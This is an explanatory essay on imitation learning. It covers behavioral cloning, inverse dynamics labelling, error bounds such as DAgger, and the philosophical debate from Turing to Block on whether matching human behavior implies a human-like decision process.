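# Behavioral resemblance and human-like decision processes in imitation agents

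## What an imitation agent learns from human behavior

An imitation agent is a computer program trained to choose the actions people chose in recorded situations. The recordings may contain a video game player's key presses, a driver's steering, or the motions of a robot arm that a person controlled remotely. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the goal as acquiring the policy of a proficient agent, called the expert. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to an agent's available actions based on what it observes.

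The survey separates methods that copy how an expert solves a task from methods that try to work out why the expert acts that way. The second family, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal that would explain the expert's choices. Behavioral cloning, the foundational method of the first family, does not infer a goal. Its training data contain only what was on the screen and what the person did, not what the person wanted or noticed. An agent can therefore match people's actions (a behavioral match) without using the same information, perception and computation to produce them (a process match). Researchers disagree about how far a behavioral match is evidence of a process match, and their disagreement centers on details of how the training works.

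### Behavioral cloning step by step

Behavior cloning starts with recordings of human behavior. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to play 3D games with keyboard and mouse. They used more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, recorded at 20 frames per second. Each frame *t* pairs the screen image, *o*<sub>t</sub>, with the player's key presses and mouse movement, *a*<sub>t</sub>, which gives about 600 million pairs.

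A neural network then serves as the policy. It takes in the frames up to the present and outputs a probability for each possible action, written π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training changes the weights so as to lower the prediction loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

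Each term in the loss is small if the policy gave a high probability to the action the person took. If a player pressed the jump key, a policy that gave jumping a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that gave it 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss does not depend on whether the policy wins the game. When people act differently in the same situation, the loss is lowest if the policy's probabilities equal the human frequencies. For example, if 70% of players turn left at a fork and nothing on the screen indicates which players will, the best prediction is 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. So an ideal cloned policy would reproduce the action statistics of the data, meaning how often, in what order and in which recorded situations each action occurs.

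In deployment the weights stay fixed. The program feeds live frames to the network, draws an action from the output probabilities and sends it to the game, which produces the next frame.

The loss formula does not refer to how the network arrives at its probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities on every recorded frame therefore have the same loss, even if one responds to the enemy on the screen and the other to a flicker in the corner that happens to accompany the enemy. Training tends to produce whichever of the two is easier for that network to learn, and there is no obvious reason why that should also be easier for a person. In *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024) cloned the movement of professionals in a team shooting game. They count it as an advantage that their type of network can imitate the effect of complex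 human decisions without modeling the intermediate steps behind them.

### How VPT turned video into training data

Behavioral cloning needs the actions as well as the images, and most internet video does not include a record of the actions. A video of someone playing Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering and building, shows a tree being cut down but not which mouse button the player pressed. OpenAI pointed out when it presented its Minecraft agent that text does not have this problem, because the next word in a sentence is itself the label.

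In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI got round this with a second model. They paid contractors to play while a recorder logged their key presses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. Seeing later frames makes this far easier than predicting the player's next action from past frames alone, as a policy must. For example, if the inventory screen opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the inventory key. On held-out contractor play, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. It needed roughly a hundredth of the data that a cloned policy did.

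The team then searched the web for Minecraft videos, found about 270,000 hours, and filtered them down to about 70,000 hours of clean footage in the right game mode. The inverse dynamics model labeled all of it with inferred actions. The team then used behavioral cloning to train a policy with half a billion weights on this footage, using the loss given above with the inferred actions in place of recorded ones. The policy receives only present and past frames because it has to act live.

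The cloned agent chopped trees, swam, hunted and sometimes made a crafting table, which is needed for most of the game's technology. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues later trained the agent further by cloning early-game footage and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each valuable item. This version crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its ten-minute games, but it is no longer a pure imitator, because the reward also shaped its behavior.

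Action labels inferred from video are guesses, and some actions are hard to infer. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), a study of inverse dynamics in games, lists several reasons: a camera can keep gliding after the player has stopped steering it, different actions can produce the same picture, and a car pressed against a wall looks almost the same when its wheels turn. A policy cloned from such labels learns actions that are consistent with the video but may differ slightly from the ones the player took.

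Developers have scaled up imitation learning by using software to label the actions in videos. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used behavior cloning to train a gaming agent on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with automatically extracted actions. According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 labeled hours of screen recordings and used it to label 11 million more. Policies trained on the inferred labels beat those trained on contractors' true labels at several mouse tasks but improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to labeling noise.

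### Where an agent can differ from a person

A decision process here consists of the information an agent uses, how it perceives that information, and how it computes an action from it. An agent can press the same key as a person but differ from that person in any of these three respects.

The bot that Durst and colleagues built receives the positions of up to ten players, five per team, even when walls hide them. A human player, by contrast, has to see or hear an opponent or learn their position from a teammate.

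Yue and colleagues' agent was affected by image differences that people could not see. Their code shrank each frame to 192 by 192 pixels before the network received it, but the training program and the live program used different functions to do this. The mismatch contributed to a gap between strong training scores and poor play, and the problem eased once the team made the two functions identical to the last bit.

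The Counter-Strike bot also computes its moves differently from a human player. In a single pass of about 8 milliseconds, it works out the next movement of every player on both teams from the current state of the game alone. A human player chooses only their own movement and remembers which corners are already clear. Durst and colleagues deliberately left out earlier states because the bot tended to repeat its last action when it had them. Expert viewers complained, among other things, that the bots rechecked areas they had already cleared, roughly as one would expect of a player without memory.

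An imitation agent can learn to rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the demonstrator's action in the data but did not cause it. The standard example, which Yue and colleagues take from earlier work, is a car's brake light. The light is on in nearly every frame in which the driver is braking, so a policy can predict braking well by responding to the light. This is useless once the policy has to drive, because the light comes on only after someone brakes. A cloned policy's reliance on such a cue instead of the real cause is called causal confusion, and experimenters have deliberately produced it in several settings.

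A surplus is the opposite: the agent has something relevant and accurate that people lack. It may register the exact value of every pixel, know where a hidden opponent is, or react very fast. Standard Intelligence reports that its system takes 11 milliseconds to go from screen capture to action. Durst and colleagues let their bot change its movement command only every 125 milliseconds, to imitate the delay of a human hand on a keyboard.

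Poor performance tends to reveal a shortcut, because the accidental link between cue and action eventually breaks. It will not reveal a surplus, which may keep working in new situations and make the agent look like an unusually good human player. The two are not always easy to distinguish, though. Exact pixel values are a surplus in principle, but sensitivity to them hurt the agent's performance in the resizing episode.

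### Two senses of acting for a reason

Suppose a cloned driving policy brakes as a pedestrian steps into the road. In one sense, it braked because of the pedestrian if its action depended on the pedestrian. An experimenter can test this by removing the pedestrian from the image and leaving everything else unchanged. If the probability of braking drops, the action depended on the pedestrian. A deliberate change of this kind is called an intervention, and it can distinguish a policy that responds to pedestrians from one that responds to a brake light.

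In the other sense, an agent acts for a reason if it has beliefs and aims that justify the action. A human driver who brakes believes that someone is ahead, wants to avoid a collision, and believes that braking will prevent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* makes a related distinction between normative reasons, which favor an action from the viewpoint of a well-informed, impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favor it and is guided by. Explanatory reasons, which only account for why the action happened, come closest to dependence.

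*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formalizes the belief-and-aim sense of intention in a way that can apply to machines. It defines intention using the agent's subjective causal model, which is the agent's own picture of what causes what. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in this model. An agent that does not believe it can influence an outcome therefore cannot intend to cause it. On this account, a policy intends to spare the pedestrian only if it represents that braking would keep the pedestrian unharmed.

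An imitation agent's output can depend on the scene without the agent representing the consequences of its actions. A motion-sensor lamp responds to passers-by, but nobody supposes that it wants to light their way. The behavioral cloning loss does not require the network to represent consequences, or even to use the same cues as the human, since a correlated cue can be enough to predict the human's actions. The network might still learn to represent consequences because doing so helps prediction, but showing this would take evidence about its internal representations, beyond the fact that its output changes with the scene.

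### Logged and closed-loop evaluation

Researchers score imitation agents in two ways, both of which measure behavior. In logged evaluation, they run the agent on human recordings kept out of training and compare its predictions with what the person did. The next frame always comes from the recording, whatever the agent predicts. In closed-loop evaluation, the agent's own actions determine what it observes next.

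The scores can diverge because errors compound in a closed loop. A policy that steers slightly too far right soon reaches a view that few or no human recordings contain. Because of this distribution shift, its training gives little guidance, and its next error is likely to be larger. To counter this shift, Yue and colleagues let a trained policy play under supervision, had a person take over when it got stuck, and added the person's corrections to the training data.

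Some failures cannot show up in a log of human behavior. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost robot arm and compared their errors on held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 trials on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials, and in 96% of the 110 the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations began with an idle stretch, which always ended because the human eventually moved. On the robot, a policy that predicts "stay still" gets the same view again and repeats the prediction. Matched models succeeded in 2 of 40 trials when the training data included the idle stretch and in 34 of 70 when it was removed.

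Part of the reason the ranking is reversed is that Cowling measured that policy's error over fewer future steps than the others'. But two other policies, both scored over the same number of steps, had almost equal errors and succeeded in 38% and 73% of trials. Logged scores are still somewhat useful. For the weaker of those two policies, in trials where the arm moved at all, lower error was quite closely correlated with higher success (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be perfect).

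Games show the same gap between prediction and performance. Players hold keys down for many frames, so a network can predict well by copying the previous action. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in an earlier model from the group behind the 8,300-hour data set. The copying network did well on logged data but played badly until they hid past actions from it. With VPT, by contrast, the policy's loss on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training data, but the agent's results in the game did not get worse. The loss may have risen because contractors play differently from people who post videos or because the footage looks different. Baker and colleagues write that loss did not consistently track performance, and that this often slowed their work.

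## The view that matching behavior is enough

On one view, an imitation agent only needs to act as people do, and how it arrives at its actions does not matter. If a self-driving car brakes in time, the pedestrian is safe whether or not the car's computation resembles a human driver's thinking. People who hold this view can accept that the agent's decision process is strange, because they think the strangeness makes no difference to others on the road as long as the behavior matches.

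### Turing's replacement of the question

The best-known form of the view comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Typing hides bodies and voices, so the interrogator can judge only intellectual abilities. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

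The standard here is human behavior, even when it is flawed. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the respondent answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can still play the imitation game well. His reply addresses only the risk of failing a machine that does think, and leaves open whether a machine could play well without thinking.

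Turing also argued that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states, given a table of how that machine responds. One of his examples is a wheel that turns by a third of a rotation every second unless a lever stops it. A computer using the table would produce the same outputs without containing a wheel. Identical behavior can therefore come from very different mechanisms, and a defender of the view would question whether that difference matters to an observer.

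### From past performance to dispositions

Passing one test is a poor definition of intelligence, though. The philosopher Ned Block explained why in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If being intelligent simply means passing the Turing test, then the test cannot be wrong. It makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for an irrelevant reason, such as a faulty keyboard. The usual repair is to define intelligence by dispositions, meaning what a system would do in each situation it could face, whether or not it ever faces it. (Block rejects this version too, with an imagined machine that, as Grant (2022) sets out in lecture slides, finds each reply in a finite tree of sensible conversations.)

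An imitation agent's dispositions are unusually easy to state, because the policy consists of them. The dispositional version of the view requires that

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid h) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every possible history } h$$

where a history *h* is any sequence of frames, recorded or not, and π<sub>human</sub> is the probability that a person would take action *a* after observing it. Recordings cover only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. Yue and colleagues' data set has about 600 million frames. A gray image of 192 by 192 pixels, with 256 shades, can take more than 10<sup>88,000</sup> values. Nearly all of those images look like static and will never come up in a game, so agreement on every possible input is more than anyone needs. Agreement on the recordings may still be too little.

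### Imitating people who behave acceptably

A practical version of the view appears in AI safety. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that an agent that imitates aligned human behavior "sufficiently well" should itself be aligned. By aligned they mean that it behaves as its user intends. Since this definition refers only to behavior, the claim is nearly true by definition, and the difficulty lies in the words "sufficiently well".

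Leike and colleagues still had doubts about imitation. Experts must provide the demonstrations, which may cost much more than feedback from non-experts. Much of the thinking behind a hard task also leaves little trace in a person's actions. For example, someone may solve a problem by recalling a similar one from another field, and a record of their keystrokes would hardly reflect that. A learned reward function, which scores behavior, might also carry over to new situations more easily than learned behavior does. Even a perfect imitator would improve on its source only in speed and consistency. They concluded that imitation probably would not keep up with other methods in the long run, but that imitation agents might serve as research assistants for other alignment work.

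These doubts, including the one about hidden thinking, are about how hard it will be to match people's behavior. None is a worry that an agent could match it throughout and still be misaligned because its process was alien. A supporter of the view can accept them all and ask how close the match has to be.

### How much damage a small error can do

Learning theory offers a way to answer that. In the standard setup, each step has a cost between 0 and 1 (say, 0 for being on the road and 1 for being off it), and *J*(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over *T* steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over situations that the demonstrator met. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved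 earlier. If π\* is the demonstrator's policy, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

The policy makes *T*ε errors on average along the demonstrator's path, so its chance of making at least one is at most *T*ε. Until its first error, it is in the same situations as the demonstrator and incurs the same costs. After that, because of distribution shift, its error rate on the demonstrator's situations no longer indicates how often it will err. In the worst case, it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying *T*ε by *T* gives the bound.

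If a policy plays for one minute at 20 actions a second and gets one action in a thousand wrong, then *T* = 1,200, ε = 0.001, and *T*²ε = 1,440. The total cost over the minute cannot exceed 1,200 anyway, so the bound is no help. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of at most 12, which is 1% of the maximum, the policy could make only one error in 120,000 actions, or one in 100 minutes.

Real policies often do better than a worst-case bound, but the extra cost can still be large. Suppose a policy is right 99.9% of the time in logged evaluation, its errors occur independently, and the first one puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the minute. The expected extra cost is then about 500 out of 1,200. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

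Their remedy is a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts by cloning the demonstrator as usual. The cloned policy then acts, and the demonstrator provides the action they would have taken in each situation the policy reached. The method adds these pairs to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. (The human corrections in Yue and colleagues' data were roughly of this kind.) With enough rounds and data, the guarantee for the best resulting policy becomes

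$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could reach on the situations the successive policies visited. The recovery factor *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, *uT*ε is 1.2*u*. If the demonstrator can always undo a mistake within a second, *u* is at most about 20 and the term is at most 24. If a single mistake can ruin the whole minute, *u* is as large as *T* and the term is 1,440 again. An error rate of 0.001 may also be harder to reach on the messier situations an imperfect policy gets into than on the demonstrator's.

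This result supports the behavioral view. DAgger improves the guarantee only by changing the situations in which the agent's actions have to match the expert's, without making the agent's perception or computation any more human.

### What later theory changed

The *T*² bound gave plain cloning a worse reputation than it deserved. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyzed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one given in the previous section. They showed that with *n* recorded episodes the extra cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

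$$\frac{8R \,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total cost of an episode and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. If every step can cost up to 1, then *R* = *T* and the bound grows in proportion to *T*, not to its square. If the only cost is losing the game at the end, *T* drops out altogether.

Their proof replaces the error rate per action with the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in an episode. The two face the same situations until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and the extra cost is at most *R* times this chance. An error rate of 0.001 means an average of 1.2 errors a minute. If those errors all fell in 1% of the demonstrator's minutes, with 120 in each, the extra cost would be at most 0.01 × 1,200 = 12, compared with 1,440 under the older bound. The logarithmic loss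 suits this argument because the log probabilities of the actions, summed over an episode, measure how well the policy predicts the whole episode.

The result holds when the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and the imitator's network can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues tested the result with demonstrators that were neural networks, and gave the imitators the same architecture. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the imitators noticeably worse.

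Human demonstrators vary in how they act, and Foster and colleagues proved that for such demonstrators the number of recordings needed can grow with *T*², even if the learner may ask for corrections. People also make slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied learners that see a demonstrator's slips but have to perform as well as the same demonstrator without them. In the worst case, a learner that has only recordings needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with episode length. If the demonstrator slips on 1% of actions, the growth factor in their result exceeds 170,000 over 1,200 steps. Corrections on the learner's own path reduce the growth to a polynomial. A supporter of the view therefore has to say whether the agent should match the demonstrator's behavior with or without the slips. A player in Turing's game should sometimes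 get the sum wrong, but Leike and colleagues presumably want an agent that carries out the user's intentions without the slips.

A network may also be unable to represent the person. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a demonstrator whose actions depend on the full history and a policy that receives only the present state. Durst and colleagues' memoryless Counter-Strike bot is such a policy. Rohatgi and colleagues proved a limit on every training objective that sums a loss over steps when the network cannot represent the demonstrator. In the worst case, the ratio of the trained policy's gap from the demonstrator to that of the best policy the network could represent grows at least in proportion to *T*. A difference between the information available to the person and to the policy, which is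 part of the decision process, can thus undo a guarantee about behavior.

Robot demonstrations provide evidence of such a difference. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. The person's action was easiest to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier, not the current one. Policies that acted on old images also succeeded at least as often as policies that planned several actions from one image and carried them out in a row, as is usual in robotics.

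When actions are continuous, Foster and colleagues' argument gives nothing useful, because a cloned steering angle is never exactly the driver's and some departure during an episode is therefore certain. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error when it acts can be exponentially larger, as *T* grows, than its error on the demonstrator's data. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away. The result does not cover some of the more complex policies now common in robotics, or demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), dividing the angle into a limited number of bins still generally leaves an error that grows at least in proportion to *T*.

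An agent can also perform well without matching the expert's behavior. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the learner queries the expert for actions along the learner's own path. The learner can equal the expert's results even if it cannot represent the expert's policy, provided it can represent how much reward the expert would go on to collect after each action. Such an agent may do well while visiting quite different situations from the expert, so its score would not be evidence that it behaves like the expert, let alone thinks like the expert.

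### Which situations the match has to cover

These guarantees also assume that the agent acts in the same environment where the demonstrator made the recordings. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when the environments differ. If the expert's situations in the new environment never occur in the old one, even unlimited recordings from the old one cannot determine what the expert would do, because many policies fit every recorded action but disagree elsewhere. For experts who always act the same way in the same situation, the paper's algorithm uses this disagreement to decide when to stop. It runs one policy that fits the recordings, compares it with a small set of others that also fit, and stops the agent the first time they disagree. To choose that set, it needs examples of the situations the expert reaches in the new environment, such as dashcam footage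 from an unfamiliar city, but not the expert's actions there.

On the behavioral view, an agent must match human behavior in the situations it will actually meet, including those its own errors lead to and those nobody recorded. It need not match on every possible image, but a high score on held-out recordings is not enough, because an agent that seemed to match reliably can stop matching when a familiar scene is altered.

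People do not all reach the same action in the same way, which is a problem for a critic who may still want the agent to reach its actions the way people do. Most drivers recognize a red light by its color, but a color-blind driver may recognize it by its position, and nobody would say that this driver only imitates stopping at a red light. Simchowitz and colleagues mention that robot demonstrations often contain several strategies for one task. A policy cloned from thousands of players has no single human process to copy.

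This is a good reply to anyone who demands an exact process match, but it is a weaker reason to trust an agent in new situations. The two drivers may well act differently at a junction with a single lamp that flashes either red or yellow, because its position doesn't indicate its color. People can usually predict one another in unfamiliar situations partly because they have similar eyes, memories and aims. Someone who knows only that a cloned policy matched people on recordings can't assume these similarities, and has to test the agent in the new situations or find another reason to expect the match to continue.

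## The view that the process behind the behavior matters

Someone who thinks that matching behavior is not enough may be making either of two claims. The conceptual claim is that the process is part of what intelligence is, so a system could act like an intelligent person in every situation and still lack intelligence because of how it produces its actions. The practical claim is that the process determines what an agent will do in untested situations. An engineer with no opinion on whether a driving policy thinks may still worry that it will fail to brake in an unfamiliar city. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for the conceptual claim, and a small calculation is enough to support the practical one.

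### Block's conversation machine

Block argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses the word "capacity" instead of "disposition" to state this idea in its strongest form. A person who is paralyzed or has decided to play dumb still has the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to.

To build the machine, a large and clever team of programmers starts with every series of sentences that people could type one after another within an hour. The number of these series is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and typists have a limited speed. The team goes through them all and records on a tape those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them all as one person would, such as Block's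 imaginary Aunt Bertha.

An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour and does nothing except look for matching text.

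If the programmers did their job, the machine can answer sensibly whatever the interrogator types. It therefore has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence, yet according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the tape. A two-way radio also gives out sensible replies that someone else thought of, but that person has to hear the question first. The programmers never learn what the interrogator typed, so the capacity to answer belongs to the machine.

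So the machine can reply sensibly to anything but is not intelligent, which means the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. An intelligent person can have the same capacity, so the difference in intelligence must come from how the two produce their replies.

This conclusion rules out only one kind of processing. Block does not specify which kinds are good enough, beyond remarking that they need a certain "richness", and he does not require an intelligent system to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, until psychologists discover that the Martians' minds work quite differently from ours. Block calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny on that ground that they are intelligent. By the same reasoning, an imitation agent with a decision process unlike ours could still be intelligent, as long as the process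 was more complex than looking up an answer.

The argument also applies beyond conversation. If sensory input can be rounded to some finite precision without changing behavior, then only finitely many sensory histories are possible in a given time, and programmers could in principle list an action for each. An agent that receives pixels and presses keys already has finitely many possible input histories in a given time. Its equivalent of the tape would be a table that lists the action a person would take after every possible history of frames.

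### Objections to the machine

Block's machine could not be built because it would have to store too many conversations. Block uses an estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. A smaller version stores a tree with a single reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 sentences multiply the number of branches, but the tree still ends in 10<sup>750</sup> branches. It has 10<sup>90</sup> branches by the interrogator's sixth sentence, and the observable universe contains only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

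Block replies that the machine does not have to be feasible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. Block adds, less convincingly, that the machine might be physically possible. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. And a machine that only had to do as well as a bored and inattentive human might manage with a smaller tree and some conversational tricks.

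In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculates how long a Turing test a machine could pass using stored replies if it had to obey physical law, taking communication time into account. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as no more than a few seconds. Earlier, Shieber (2006) had proposed treating a pass as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence. Roughly, a machine that stored replies to a tiny share of the possible questions might pass by luck, but an interrogator free to choose any question would almost certainly ask one for which it had no reply.

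This is a good defense of the Turing test as a source of evidence, but it does not restore the definition that Block attacked. It treats conversation as a way of finding out that a system is not a giant table, which matters only if being a giant table would disqualify the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar point to Block, suggesting that intelligence may be the capacity to reply sensibly without the resources needed growing exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this is already a condition on internal processing, so Dennett's suggestion concedes the conceptual claim. It is also unclear how strict the condition should be. A cut-down version of the machine may qualify if a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, while human beings may fail to qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

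Another objection is that the machine works only because the test has a fixed length. An interrogator who continued past the hour would reach the end of the tape. But no person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years either. A critic can answer that people stop only for irrelevant reasons, such as death, boredom and limited memory, and could otherwise go on forever. Block accepts that people may have an unlimited capacity in this idealized sense. But describing that capacity requires separating the mechanisms for language from those for memory and motivation, and a theory that defines intelligence by behavior alone cannot include such mechanisms.

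*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but calls Block's argument unsound. It attributes this lack to the machine's linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes, and concludes that the example supports a version of behaviorism. There may be, in Wittgenstein's phrase, "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned. This argument works only if the machine's use of language falls short in some way that a list of sensible replies does not capture. One candidate is the absence of recent news from a tape finished last year. Block had anticipated this objection and pointed out that a castaway who has missed twenty-five years of news is still intelligent. A critic would need a shortcoming that no intelligent person could share, and the machine's design leaves little room for one in an hour-long conversation.

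Other philosophers think the machine is intelligent. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a human body whose brain has been replaced by a computer running a huge set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the senses, the signal to send to the muscles, and the number of the sheet to open next. With only one sheet, the body would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn. Pelczar argues that this creature would have beliefs and desires, and leaves consciousness for a separate argument. On Pelczar's account, beliefs are whatever directly causes the behavior we treat as a sign of belief, and that cause is the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. Evolution likewise favored the brain's wiring mainly for the behavior it supported.

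The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected that such a system is static because its makers wrote everything down in advance, so its earlier states do not shape its later ones as a person's thoughts do. Pelczar replies that its earlier states do shape its later ones, since the sheet now open depends on which sheets were open before and on past sensory input. In response to the point about advance writing, Pelczar imagines that a demon had listed every possible state of your brain before your birth and moved your brain from each state to the next according to the list. Pelczar thinks you would still have a mind.

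Pelczar admits that neither the causal nor the evolutionary argument is decisive, because someone can still insist that cognition includes how the brain does its job. The disagreement is about whether to call an enormous lookup table intelligent, and no experiment on an imitation agent could settle that. The answer makes no difference for predicting behavior, because the table responds properly in every situation.

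Unlike Block's machine, a real agent can't rely on a table that covers every history of frames, so its policy has to apply some compact rule to frames it has never had before. The size of such a table makes Block's machine irrelevant to engineering, but it also means that an agent's behavior in new situations depends on which rule it has learned.

### Same answers, different algorithms

Cognitive scientists care about process because they want to explain how people do things, and a program can often get the same results by other means. A computer, for example, adds numbers in binary, using different operations from the ones children learn at school. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the inputs and outputs observed in a laboratory. A strongly equivalent theory also gives the algorithm,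 the step-by-step procedure the person uses to get from input to output. An imitation agent that matches people's actions is weakly equivalent to them in the situations where the two have been compared. A process match is at least as demanding as strong equivalence, since the agent also has to start from the same information as the person.

In an experiment by the psychologist Sternberg, people memorized a few letters, saw another letter, and pressed a button to indicate whether it was in the set. They could answer correctly by searching the set until they found a match or by searching the whole set every time, but the timing would differ. If people stop at a match, each extra letter in the set should add about twice as much time when the new letter is absent from the set as when it is present, because a successful search ends about halfway through on average. Sternberg found that the extra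 time was the same in both cases. As Pylyshyn explains, this suggests that people search the whole set, although it does not feel like searching to them. Some disagreement about the result remains.

Pylyshyn also gives an example of how little ordinary behavior can reveal. A box sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain longer pattern, when the order is reversed. A model that reproduced this regularity perfectly would be easy to build but would explain almost nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English words in Morse code, where a double pulse is *i*, a single one is *e* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent German instead, the pattern would disappear, but the model would still produce it.

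The model of the box fails because it was weakly equivalent to the box only for English. Block's machine is weakly equivalent to an intelligent speaker for everything anyone could type in an hour. Discussions of behavior and process often treat these two cases as the same, although only the first gives any reason to expect surprising behavior.

### Anderson's argument that behavior may not be enough

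If the process matters, we also need to know whether behavior can reveal it. The psychologist John Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that it often cannot. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether people store mental images in a picture-like form or as abstract statements, called propositions. Anderson proved that a theory of one kind can make the same predictions as a theory of the other, even about reaction times.

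Suppose a theory has three parts. An encoding process *E* turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation, a process *T* transforms the representation, and a decoding process *D* turns the result into a response. Now take a rival form of representation that preserves all the distinctions made by the original. This means that there is a one-to-one translation *f* from the original form into the rival one, and that both *f* and its inverse are computable. The rival theory encodes a stimulus as *E*\* = *fE*. Give it the processes *T*\* = *fTf*<sup>−1</sup> and *D*\* = *Df*<sup>−1</sup>, which translate back, do what the original would have done and, in the case of *T*\*, translate forward again. The translations then cancel:

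$$D^*\,T^*\,E^*(S) = (D f^{-1})(f\,T f^{-1})(f E)(S) = D\,T\,E(S)$$

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. The processes they describe also have corresponding steps, so if each pair of steps takes the same time, the theories predict the same reaction times.

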